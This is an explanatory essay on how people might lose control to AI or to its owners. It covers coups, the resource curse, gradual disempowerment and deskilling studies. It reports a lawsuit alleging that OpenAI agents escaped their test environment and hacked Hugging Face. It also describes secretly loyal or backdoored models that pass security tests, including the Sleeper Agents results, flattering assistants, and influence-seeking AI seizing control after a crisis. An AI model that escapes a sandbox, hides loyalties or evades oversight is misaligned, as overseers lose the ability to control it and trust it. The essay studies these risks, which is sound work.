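On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over its testing. The state claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times and had made 27 of those cases public, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the claim, and the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says that every large developer faces such risks, according to Inc. Russia. It is also letting outside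 researchers examine some of its unreleased models, but only the models and training periods agreed in advance.

The lawsuit also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in training got out of its test environment and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

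## Would the master be the machine or the people who own it?

California is suing OpenAI, not the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since nobody can sue a program. Many critics of the AI industry think the wider debate about AI enslaving humanity should also focus on the people behind the machines. They argue that AI can subordinate people only as an instrument of other people, much as a landlord uses a fence to keep villagers off the common.

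The economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis argues in UnHerd's *AI and the false consciousness trap* (2026) that the owners would be the masters. He compares people who call chatbots conscious to people who take the phrase "selfish gene" literally. Genes don't want anything, and he thinks chatbots don't either. The chatbots' owners, whom he calls techlords, want people to buy whatever is most profitable. He expects AI assistants to remember everything their users have told them and to steer them as far as they will tolerate. He thinks users who believe that a conscious mind is advising them will be grateful for it. "Our slavery," he writes, "will be one we have consented to, enthusiastically."

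He also thinks the question is who owns what, whether or not the machines are conscious. If they are, the companies own an army of slaves, and if they aren't, the belief that they are helps the companies treat their customers as an extension of company property.

*Can we escape AI slavery?* (2026), an earlier essay by Varoufakis, explains why companies would want such power. When the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a free rival to ChatGPT, it showed that anyone who sells AI by subscription can be undercut overnight. Companies can earn more reliable income, which Varoufakis calls cloud rent, from customers who can't leave. He thinks that switching assistants after many years will feel more like a divorce than finding another shop.

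The commercial motive is plausible, but consciousness seems to have little to do with it. Nadia could come to rely on her assistant for invoices and invitations while thinking of it as a clever calendar. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also didn't have to be conscious to do something OpenAI didn't want.

### When software is the boss

Some employers already use software to assign work, monitor workers and decide whom to dismiss. Colin Lecher of The Verge reported in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (2019) that Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year for working too slowly. Its system tracked each worker's pace and could issue warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input. Workers couldn't argue with the system, though they could quit, and Amazon said that supervisors could override it.

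*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment directly relevant to whether machines hide the people behind them. For 15 days in a warehouse run by the Chinese company Alibaba, half the workers, chosen at random, got their lists of goods to collect from a machine, and the other half got theirs from a person. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups. Yet the workers who dealt with the machine thought the process was fairer, by about one standard deviation, and picked goods 16 to 18 per cent more efficiently.

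This supports half of what Varoufakis says. People accepted a company's rule more readily when it seemed to come from a machine. But they probably did so because they thought a machine would have no favourites, which is nearly the opposite of thinking it had a mind. The experiment was about who collects which goods, so workers might feel differently about a machine that dismissed them.

Lawmakers have concentrated on dismissal. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. A human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss them, and they can ask for an explanation and a review. The directive also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. California adopted a law against dismissal by AI alone in September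 2026, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on automated decisions at work.

How much such laws achieve will depend on what the human reviewer does. A manager who approves two hundred dismissals in a morning isn't really deciding anything. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, ruling under older data protection law, found that Uber had dismissed several drivers by automated decision and that its staff had little more than a symbolic role. A reviewer needs time, access to the evidence and permission to disagree with the software. Providing these costs money, and companies often buy the software to cut costs.

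### Why rulers have needed the ruled

Amazon still needs workers to take goods off shelves, which gives those workers some power over the company. Rulers have needed people in a similar way. La Boétie's tyrant had only two hands, so other people had to grow his food, pay his taxes, fight his wars and keep his records.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people mainly because those people bring in money or could threaten their leaders' hold on power. A government builds schools because educated workers pay more tax. Software companies have offered free meals and laundry because good engineers could otherwise go to a competitor.

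Weapons have also affected how widely power is shared. Drago and Laine cite research by McInnes and colleagues on the ancient world, where bronze was so scarce that a few warriors in chariots could dominate everyone else. Once smiths learned to work iron, states could arm a large part of the population, and power became less concentrated. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men, at a time when it could hardly have refused it to soldiers returning from the trenches.

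People a ruler needs can also refuse orders at the critical moment. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and ordered an elite unit called Alpha to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

### A coup that needs no soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that anyone who tries to seize a country normally needs thousands of others to go along with it. Advanced AI could do those people's jobs and would not have to share their scruples. The paper describes three ways in which a small group, or even one person, might exploit this.

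The simplest way for a person to become the master is for a head of state to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him personally. This could begin for a respectable reason, because generals would want drones as fast as a rival country's. Once drones made up most of the army, he could ignore an election result and order them to clear protesters from the streets.

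An insider at an AI company, such as an executive, might have a model trained to be secretly loyal to him while it appeared to serve the company's customers. If the army built robots that ran on the model, the robots could pass every security test and later turn on the government. If the model helped develop its successors, it might make them loyal to him too.

A group could also keep the most capable AI to itself. Suppose a company's new model can do the work of thousands of outstanding hackers, strategists and weapons designers, and only five people are allowed to use it. They could build power for months before anyone outside the company knew what the model could do.

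There is some evidence that models can be trained to have hidden behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But reacting to a date is much simpler than being secretly loyal to a person, because a loyal model would have to recognise what served that person in situations nobody had foreseen, without ever revealing its loyalty.

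All three routes also require some carelessness by everyone else. An army that bought from several suppliers would not depend on one company's model, and auditors could look for hidden loyalties. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend both, and they want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Such a model might be a better safeguard than the Alpha officers, since bribes and threats to family would not work on it. But somebody would still have to write its rules, and a president who wanted to stay in office might insist on writing them himself.

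Their argument also creates a problem for people who mainly worry about machines taking over. An AI that reliably does what its user wants is less likely to seize power for itself, but more useful to a user who wants to seize power.

### The comparison with oil states

A government could stop needing its people without a coup if it got its money elsewhere. Some governments already get theirs by selling oil. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner summarise two decades of research which claims that states with oil are more likely to be autocratic, have weak bureaucracies, suffer civil conflict and grow slowly. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on politics. If a state lives on taxes from AI companies, it gains little by educating people whose work nobody will pay for.

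Oman and Equatorial Guinea illustrate the range of outcomes, in figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the early 1970s, and autocrats ruled them for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog think rulers such as Oman's spent more on their people because they had reason to fear a revolt.

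It is harder to establish whether oil itself makes governments less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that most earlier studies compared different countries over short periods. A country's history, for example, might explain both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy. They therefore followed changes within each country, and found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with damage to democracy.

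Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, re-examined the same data, which begin in 1800. They accept that there may have been no curse before the 1970s, but find a pronounced one since about 1980. They argue that it emerged because governments in developing countries only began to capture most of the profits from their oil during the 1970s.

In a later study, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) found that 33 of 36 countries were more democratic ten years after their oil production peaked. Many countries without oil also became more democratic in the late twentieth century, but even relative to that general trend, the oil producers' democracy scores rose by an average of 9 percentage points after 15 years, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. This is decent evidence that oil money helps governments ignore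 their people, at least when the government gets the money.

AI is not much like oil yet. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center defines rent as income that comes from outside the country, takes little work to generate and goes mainly to the government. AI companies earn much of their income at home, spend enormous sums to earn it and keep most of what is left. Competitors can also copy a good model, but not an oil field. Full automation would remove some of these differences, since AI could do the work and a government could tax or nationalise the companies. Drago and Laine add that AI, unlike oil, won't run out, so a state would never have to prepare to do without it.

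They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies began to provide a share as large as oil does in those countries, it would be a warning sign, although Norway shows that the money need not ruin a country. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 for every inhabitant. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden notes that the country already had a stable democracy, working courts and little corruption when it found oil. The quality of a country's institutions when the AI money arrives could therefore matter a great deal.

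Drago and Laine doubt that autocracies could follow Oman, because a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones would have less reason to fear a revolt. They also think the owners of AI could manage without ordinary customers, by trading land, energy, chips and robots among themselves. Varoufakis expects instead that as machines replace paid workers, people will have less to spend and the owners' income will eventually collapse. Drago and Laine are right that an economy could in principle produce only what states and billionaires want. But a supermarket chain would go bankrupt long before the economy reached that point, so its owners would have strong reason to oppose the change.

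### What owners cannot check

All this assumes that the owners stay in charge, which one reader doubted in a comment on *The Intelligence Curse*. The reader argued that if AI could do every job in the economy, it could also make weapons, and that companies are racing to build more capable systems while understanding little of what happens inside them.

Owners have lost control of their property before. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought foreign boys as slaves and trained them as soldiers, called mamluks, partly because boys with no family in the country had nobody else to be loyal to. In 1250 a group of mamluks murdered the sultan, and mamluks ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. A dictator who replaced his army with machines would run a similar risk. He would no longer have soldiers who could refuse his orders, but he would also have nobody to send against the machines if they disobeyed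 him.

A company could lose control much less dramatically. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace junior staff first, then managers, and eventually, at a few companies, the chief executive, because people would slow the system down. They admit the last stage is very speculative. Such a company's directors would still have the legal right to overrule the AI, but they would learn about the business from reports written by AI and would probably have to ask another AI for a second opinion.

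Shareholders have been in a similar position for a long time. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described how the owners of large American companies had left control to professional managers. The arrangement works tolerably well because owners can hire an auditor who understands the accounts and replace managers who cheat. Both remedies require someone outside management who can do the managers' job, or at least judge it.

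Ownership is still a good guide to who should answer for AI. Once OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing, it could still stop them. A court can order a company to pay for damage its AI causes, which gives the company a reason to keep people who can check the next model.

But a company that keeps such people has to pay them and wait for them, and its competitors might not. Suppose two shipping companies let AI set their routes and prices, but one requires a human to understand every major decision. If this makes its ships sail a day late, it may lose its customers, and its directors may drop the rule to save the company. People would then have lost control of both companies, even though neither board had handed power to anyone and no machine had seized it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues fear that states could lose control in much the same way.

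## How could people lose control without anyone seizing it?

The directors of those two shipping companies lost control through choices they made to keep their customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies could lose control through similar choices, even if no AI system sought power and each one did what its users asked. They presented a version of the argument at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning under the title *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

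### Why institutions serve people

Companies need people both as workers and as customers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that selling a cup of coffee in a rich country takes many farmers, drivers and baristas, most of them working for their own benefit, and a customer who has money mainly because somebody pays her to work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent for over a century.

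People keep institutions serving their interests partly by deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a shop. Kulveit and colleagues, who use "alignment" for institutions as well as AI systems, call this explicit alignment. They think implicit alignment, in which institutions look after people because they can't run without them, matters more. An army, for example, has to feed its soldiers whatever the generals think of them. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

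AI could weaken both economic and political pressure. A strike works because the work stops, so it achieves little if machines carry on. A boycott works because companies lose revenue. If household spending fell from 70 per cent of the economy to 7, a boycott by every household would hurt companies about as much as a boycott by one household in ten does now. An election would still change who sits in parliament, but a government that didn't need its voters' taxes, labour or obedience would lose less by ignoring them afterwards.

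### The economy

Companies have ordinary reasons to replace people with AI. A firm can copy a good AI in minutes, whereas a good accountant takes years to train, and the firm pays no minimum wage or social security contributions for the AI. Even before AI can do the bookkeeping, a student who thinks it soon will has little reason to learn, and an employer has little reason to teach her.

People may get no warning from their wages. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the work of economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over one task after another until none is left. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. In such an economy, people would be getting richer during the years when they could most easily change course.

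Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, but they may live as well as before, or better. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or protect basic freedoms, even if the society around them looks rich.

If people's share of the economy shrinks, they can struggle to afford necessities even as their incomes rise. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while people's income grows tenfold. Their share falls from nearly everything to about a tenth. If AI-run companies that want sites for data centres then push up the price of farmland fiftyfold, people can afford only a fifth as much of it as before. They might have unlimited films and excellent medical advice, and still find it hard to pay for food. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm,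 which live within a system they neither understand nor influence.

### Culture

Customs and beliefs spread when people copy them. Harmful ones can spread too, but until now they have needed living people to carry them, which limits the damage. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could remove this limit, because a belief could keep spreading among AI systems that write, recommend and read one another's work, even if it ruined every person who held it.

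An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training material for later models. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, now produce a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, though, and spread largely because people found it fascinating.

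People might welcome most of the change. AI companions, for example, have endless patience, unlike friends and relatives. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence over the countries they live in. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems would manipulate people in ideological contests that humans could barely follow.

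*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, replies that even if machines make most of the culture, people will still choose what to read and watch as long as they have most of the money. It also argues that people will notice that those who fall for harmful material do badly, and will copy those who do well. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on people keeping control of the economy.

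### The state

Kulveit and colleagues agree with Drago and Laine that governments look after people largely because they need them. They add that governments need people to obey most laws without being forced. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies within two generations after autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law.

An AI-run state might look like a great success. Crime could fall, benefits arrive on time, and elections go on as usual. But a minister might rely on AI as heavily as the directors of an automated company. If an AI drafts a 4,000-page bill, she can vote against it, but she needs another AI to tell her what the bill would do. A citizen who objects to the bill is in a worse position, and if he organises a protest, the police may predict it and block the roads before anyone arrives.

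In the absolute version, officials or their software would come to treat people mainly as a source of delay and risk. People would live under laws written for machines to read, and the state would have no practical reason to care what people thought of those laws.

### How each failure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let institutions check one another can also spread harm. Governments regulate companies, for example, and public opinion restrains governments, but for decades tobacco companies used their profits to influence both governments and public attitudes. AI companies that grew rich by replacing workers could similarly spend some of the money on lobbying against limits on the practice.

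Attempts to repair one institution may also make people rely more on another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, this replaces lost wages, but people then depend on the state for their living and have little that the state needs. If the government regulates what AI may say to protect people from manipulation, officials gain power over what the public hears. Giving voters more direct control over officials would help only if AI had not already shaped what voters wanted.

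The decline of smoking is some evidence that institutions can restrain powerful interests. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, and just over a tenth do now, because courts, doctors, governments and changing social norms eventually beat a very rich industry. But that took half a century, and it depended on doctors and jurors whom the industry could not replace. The argument for a gradual loss of control shows that institutions can fail together, but not how often they would.

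### Other slow routes

Several writers expect people to lose control slowly, though their reasons differ. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, an AI system that took over a town's policing might work very well. But the town would no longer need local officers who might refuse an unjust order, or residents willing to come forward as witnesses, so the people running the police would not have to listen to either.

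In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano worries that machines will pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people want. Machines that learn by trial and error are best at goals whose results can be measured quickly. For example, it is easier to discover which message will make Bob vote for Alice than to help Bob work out whether he should. A system told to reduce a town's reported crime may begin by catching burglars and later discourage people from reporting crimes because that is easier. People can correct the measure, and this works for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct without relying on more machines that have the same fault.

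Christiano's second worry is closer to a takeover. AI systems that seek influence might behave well until a war or cyberattack causes so many automated systems to fail together that people can't recover. After that, the AI systems would no longer have a reason to cooperate. People could also lose control quietly, when generals give an order and find that nothing obeys it. Christiano was describing what might happen if developers failed to make AI systems try to do what their users want, but Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if developers succeeded.

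*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts a single decisive disaster with smaller harms that weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and faked videos have made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The town's police system would fail on the same night as everything else, and residents would have stopped believing official messages long before.

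Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without wiping out humanity. She replies that the world is now far more connected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a local shock can quickly become global, but most of the disrupted economies recovered, so it supports only part of her argument.

A fourth idea is enfeeblement, in which people themselves become less capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, lists it among the dangers of AI. Organisations hand work to AI to keep up with their rivals, and people have less and less reason to acquire knowledge or skills. The town's council might want to take back control of the police, and the AI might let it, but nobody would remember how to investigate a burglary. Forster's Machine is the classic fictional case. Enfeeblement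 and the loss of bargaining power often go together, but either can happen alone. Skilled people could be powerless because nobody needed their skills, and an heir who owned the machines could have power without being able to do anything useful.

### An office that cannot go back

An office can lose its ability to do a job through decisions that each save money. Suppose an insurance office hands its claims to an AI and saves £30,000 a year. At first it could easily go back, because the two people who used to handle claims have only moved to another department. Then one retires and the other forgets the rules, which have changed anyway. The local college closes its course because no office in the area is hiring. Customers get used to an answer within a minute, and the new software has no screens for a human to work from. These invented figures are in thousands of pounds:

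| End of year | Total saved | Cost of restoring trained staff | Gain left after going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 5 | 150 | 150 | 0 |

Every year, the manager can truthfully report a saving of 30. The cost of restoring the staff also rises every year, but it doesn't appear in the accounts because nobody bills the office for it. In the fourth year, that cost rises by 40, which is more than the office saves. By the end of the fifth, restoring the staff would use up everything the office has saved since the start.

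The rising cost of going back does no harm if the AI keeps working well. But suppose it starts rejecting valid claims, and the resulting complaints and lawsuits make it cost 10 a year more than human staff. After one year, going back would cost 10 and pay for itself in a year. After five years, it would cost 150 and take fifteen years to pay for itself. If the company only approves spending it expects to recover within five years, it is locked in from the end of the third year, when going back costs 60. It would then keep the AI even if everyone at the company agreed that the old way was better.

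A prudent manager could keep one trained person on staff as insurance, but a competitor that didn't would have lower costs. One manager can't keep the college course open either, and each office that stops hiring trained people makes it more expensive for the others to go back to hiring them.

The office could also replace the bad AI with a better one. That would probably cost far less than 150 and would solve the problem of rejected claims. But the office would be just as dependent on AI, and somebody would have to judge whether the new system was better.

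### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why Do We Need Social Singularity?* (2026) that such accounts leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. He objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes the danger worse, so the societies they describe slide towards disaster almost unopposed. In practice, he says, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly over AI.

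Jedlička expects AI to divide societies. People whose jobs depend on it may defend it, while those it has displaced may form a resistance movement. Some people will become attached to AI companions, and others will rebel because they feel a machine is limiting their freedom. He uses the term "social singularity" for the moment when the expectation of very powerful AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. That could happen before such AI exists, so predicting disempowerment might prevent it.

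Jedlička's complaint is too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss both protest and regulation. Christiano predicted in 2019 that popular movements would demand reform and that some states would "really put on the brakes". In all these accounts people resist but fail. Jedlička is right that nobody explains in much detail what it would take for them to succeed.

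Jedlička's historical examples offer only limited reassurance. The Luddites lost, and he accepts that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI because studios could not make new films and programmes without scripts. If the studios had been able to replace them completely, a strike would not have stopped production. Past resistance is therefore partly evidence of the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove. Resistance offers more hope if people act early, while most work still needs them, as California did on a small scale with its law against dismissal by AI alone. Rising wages in the early years would make such action harder to organise.

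Countries may also take different paths. Jedlička thinks the European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, might absorb the shock better than the United States, and that China's government could control the spread of AI more tightly. Kulveit and colleagues fear that disempowerment would be global and permanent, but he doubts it. They had already argued that a country that holds back on AI will fall behind, so the most powerful economies might be those whose people have the least power.

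Much depends on how far a country that limits AI would fall behind its rivals. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, and one limits AI and grows by 2 per cent a year. If its rival grows by 3 per cent a year, the cautious country's economy will be about three-quarters as large as the rival's after thirty years, a gap many voters might accept. If the rival grows by 12 per cent, the cautious country's economy will be only about 6 per cent as large, and its government may struggle to defend the country. Jedlička's case is much stronger if the rival grows by 3 per cent than if it grows by 12 per cent. He accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

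### Could owners or honest assistants prevent it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the strongest case that at least some people would stay in charge. If machines do all the work and earn no wages, all the income goes to the people who own them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among millions of copies might keep them very low, and governments could tax whatever was left. The leaders of a few countries and companies could ask a truthful AI where their policies were heading. If it told them they were about to lose everything, they would have a strong reason to reach an agreement and would be few enough to manage it.

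After spending a couple of days with the paper, the post's author made a rough guess that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz instead expects gradual disempowerment by default, even if developers solve alignment, and thinks people would be unlikely to survive it for long.

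Ownership may not protect the owners forever. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to factory owners. Commenting on the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett argues that the aristocrats' decline came with economic growth and hardly anyone now thinks it was bad, so humanity's gradual and peaceful decline might be good too, from an impartial point of view. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, kept the same legal rights as everybody else, and had children who could become engineers. People who lost power to AI could not join the group that replaced them, and would keep their rights only if the AI systems, or whoever controlled them, continued to respect them.

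For people who own very little, it hardly matters whether the owners keep control, except that human owners might be easier to persuade. The post suggests that a government could tax AI companies, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and live on the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision every year. The plan is attractive, but future governments could repeal the law once they no longer needed the people it protected.

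Honest assistants would help too. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests and keep up with events that move too fast for humans. An assistant could explain the 4,000-page bill to a voter, find others who disliked it and negotiate on their behalf. But it would need some leverage to negotiate with. If strikes no longer had any effect, an assistant could accurately tell workers so, but it could not restore their bargaining power.

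Companies also might not sell such assistants. In the strongest opposing case the post's author can construct, customers prefer AI that flatters them, developers withdraw products that make the industry look bad, and political leaders come to believe their own systems' reassurances. The author finds this case more convincing than expected but still unlikely, because people need accurate answers in many areas where they can check them, and developers could always keep truthful models for their own use.

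These objections make it less likely that all people would lose power together, but they are much weaker evidence that most people would keep it.

### Models and tests

Researchers began to model parts of gradual disempowerment in 2026, but they have not yet tested the idea on a whole society. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that even for military AI, the field still needs a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

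*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) scores people's effective influence from 0 (none that matters) to 1 (strong), and treats the chance that a loss will be permanent as a separate question. A country under a temporary military government might score low today but have a good chance of recovery. A comfortable society that had forgotten how to run its own power stations might score high today but have little chance of regaining influence once it was lost. The paper does not assume that dependence always leads to disempowerment.

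*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a single person who takes advice from an AI. It compares how well she could have done without the adviser with how well she can expect to do now, both judged by her original goals. If she could have achieved 100 alone and can now expect 70, she has lost 30. Under the model's assumptions, as the adviser gains influence, she can guarantee less through her own choices regardless of what it advises, even though her goals haven't changed. A helpful adviser can offset the loss, and a fixed limit on its influence limits how large this kind of harm can be. The model covers only one person and leaves out the possibility that the adviser changes what she wants, so it supports only a small part of the larger argument.

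*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests how harm to individuals might grow into harm to society. Before people have to compete with AI systems working alone, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. Suppose one journalist writes an article a day, while another approves ten drafted by an AI. If the drafts are slightly exaggerated and the second journalist lets it pass, readers will get much more exaggeration than before, even though a person approved every word. So requiring a person to be involved in each decision may not ensure that the results reflect human values.

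Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how hard new laws are for people to understand. These figures would be useful but ambiguous. If workers' share of the economy fell from 60 per cent to 30, people might have lost much of their power, or they might be working half as much and living on dividends. Researchers would learn more by recording what happens when people try to change something, such as whether employers still make concessions after a strike and whether policy still changes after an election.

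## How dependent are people already, and can they go back?

The simplest way to find out how much people depend on a machine is to take it away. Researchers have done this with doctors, schoolchildren and programmers. In November 2026, a series of computer failures in the United States similarly cut off airlines, offices and bank customers from their systems.

### Doctors without their AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can now analyze the video live and draw a box around anything suspicious. Clinics track how often each doctor finds at least one adenoma, because patients of doctors who find more are less likely to later develop or die of bowel cancer.

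*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examines whether doctors who get used to AI become worse at searching without it. The study covers 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had started using AI. It compares only the colonoscopies they did without AI, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

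*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, points out the study's main weakness, which is that nobody assigned the examinations at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed at the clinics. For example, if doctors saved the AI for patients they thought likely to have growths, the remaining patients would have fewer growths to find. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

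A Norwegian trial got a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a growth at least five millimetres across:

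| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI. Once it was gone, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. So there was no clear evidence that using the AI had improved or harmed their own skills.

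Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the contrast with Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured how well they did without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors might search less actively while they are used to waiting for the AI to draw a box, and recover the habit once the boxes stop appearing. In another experiment, doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was helping them. If this explanation is right, people who want to go back may be able to. Testing it would require following the Polish doctors after they gave up the AI.

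A less comforting explanation is that the experienced Norwegians may have paid too little attention to the AI to be likely to become dependent on it. That could also be why they found no more growths with it than without it. Some doctors in the trial disliked its sound signal.

The trial could also have missed a loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the final phase. Their group had also gained well over a year of extra practice by then, which could have hidden some decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28 per cent to about 23, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

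### Pupils and programmers

Experienced doctors already have a skill to lose. People who learn with AI may never acquire it in the first place.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how practising mathematics with AI affected high-school pupils when they later worked without it. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed with teachers' help to give hints instead of answers, and some without AI. Both groups with AI did better in the practice sessions. But in a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI.

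The hints removed most of this harm. However, *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns that this result is not evidence that pupils with the safer tutor learned more than they would have without AI. The experiment's main weakness is that it covered one subject for a short time, so it does not show whether the pupils would have caught up by the end of the year.

The same can happen to adults at work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers to do two short tasks with software tools they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

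The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which was probably how they learned. Losing this skill matters because people need it to notice when the AI's code is wrong.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four programmers had it write the code, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code, but then questioned it until they understood the code. They took 24 minutes and scored 86 per cent. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent.

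These groups are tiny. People also chose their own methods, so the more curious programmers may have both asked better questions and learned more. The experiment took about an hour, and a programmer who did badly on the quiz might still learn the tools well in her second week of using them.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin then gave stricter warnings, and about a quarter still cheated. The participants may only have wanted to finish sooner, so this doesn't show that they couldn't program unaided. But if an employer asked staff to keep their skills up by working without AI on Fridays, some would probably use it anyway.

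### When AI helps people learn

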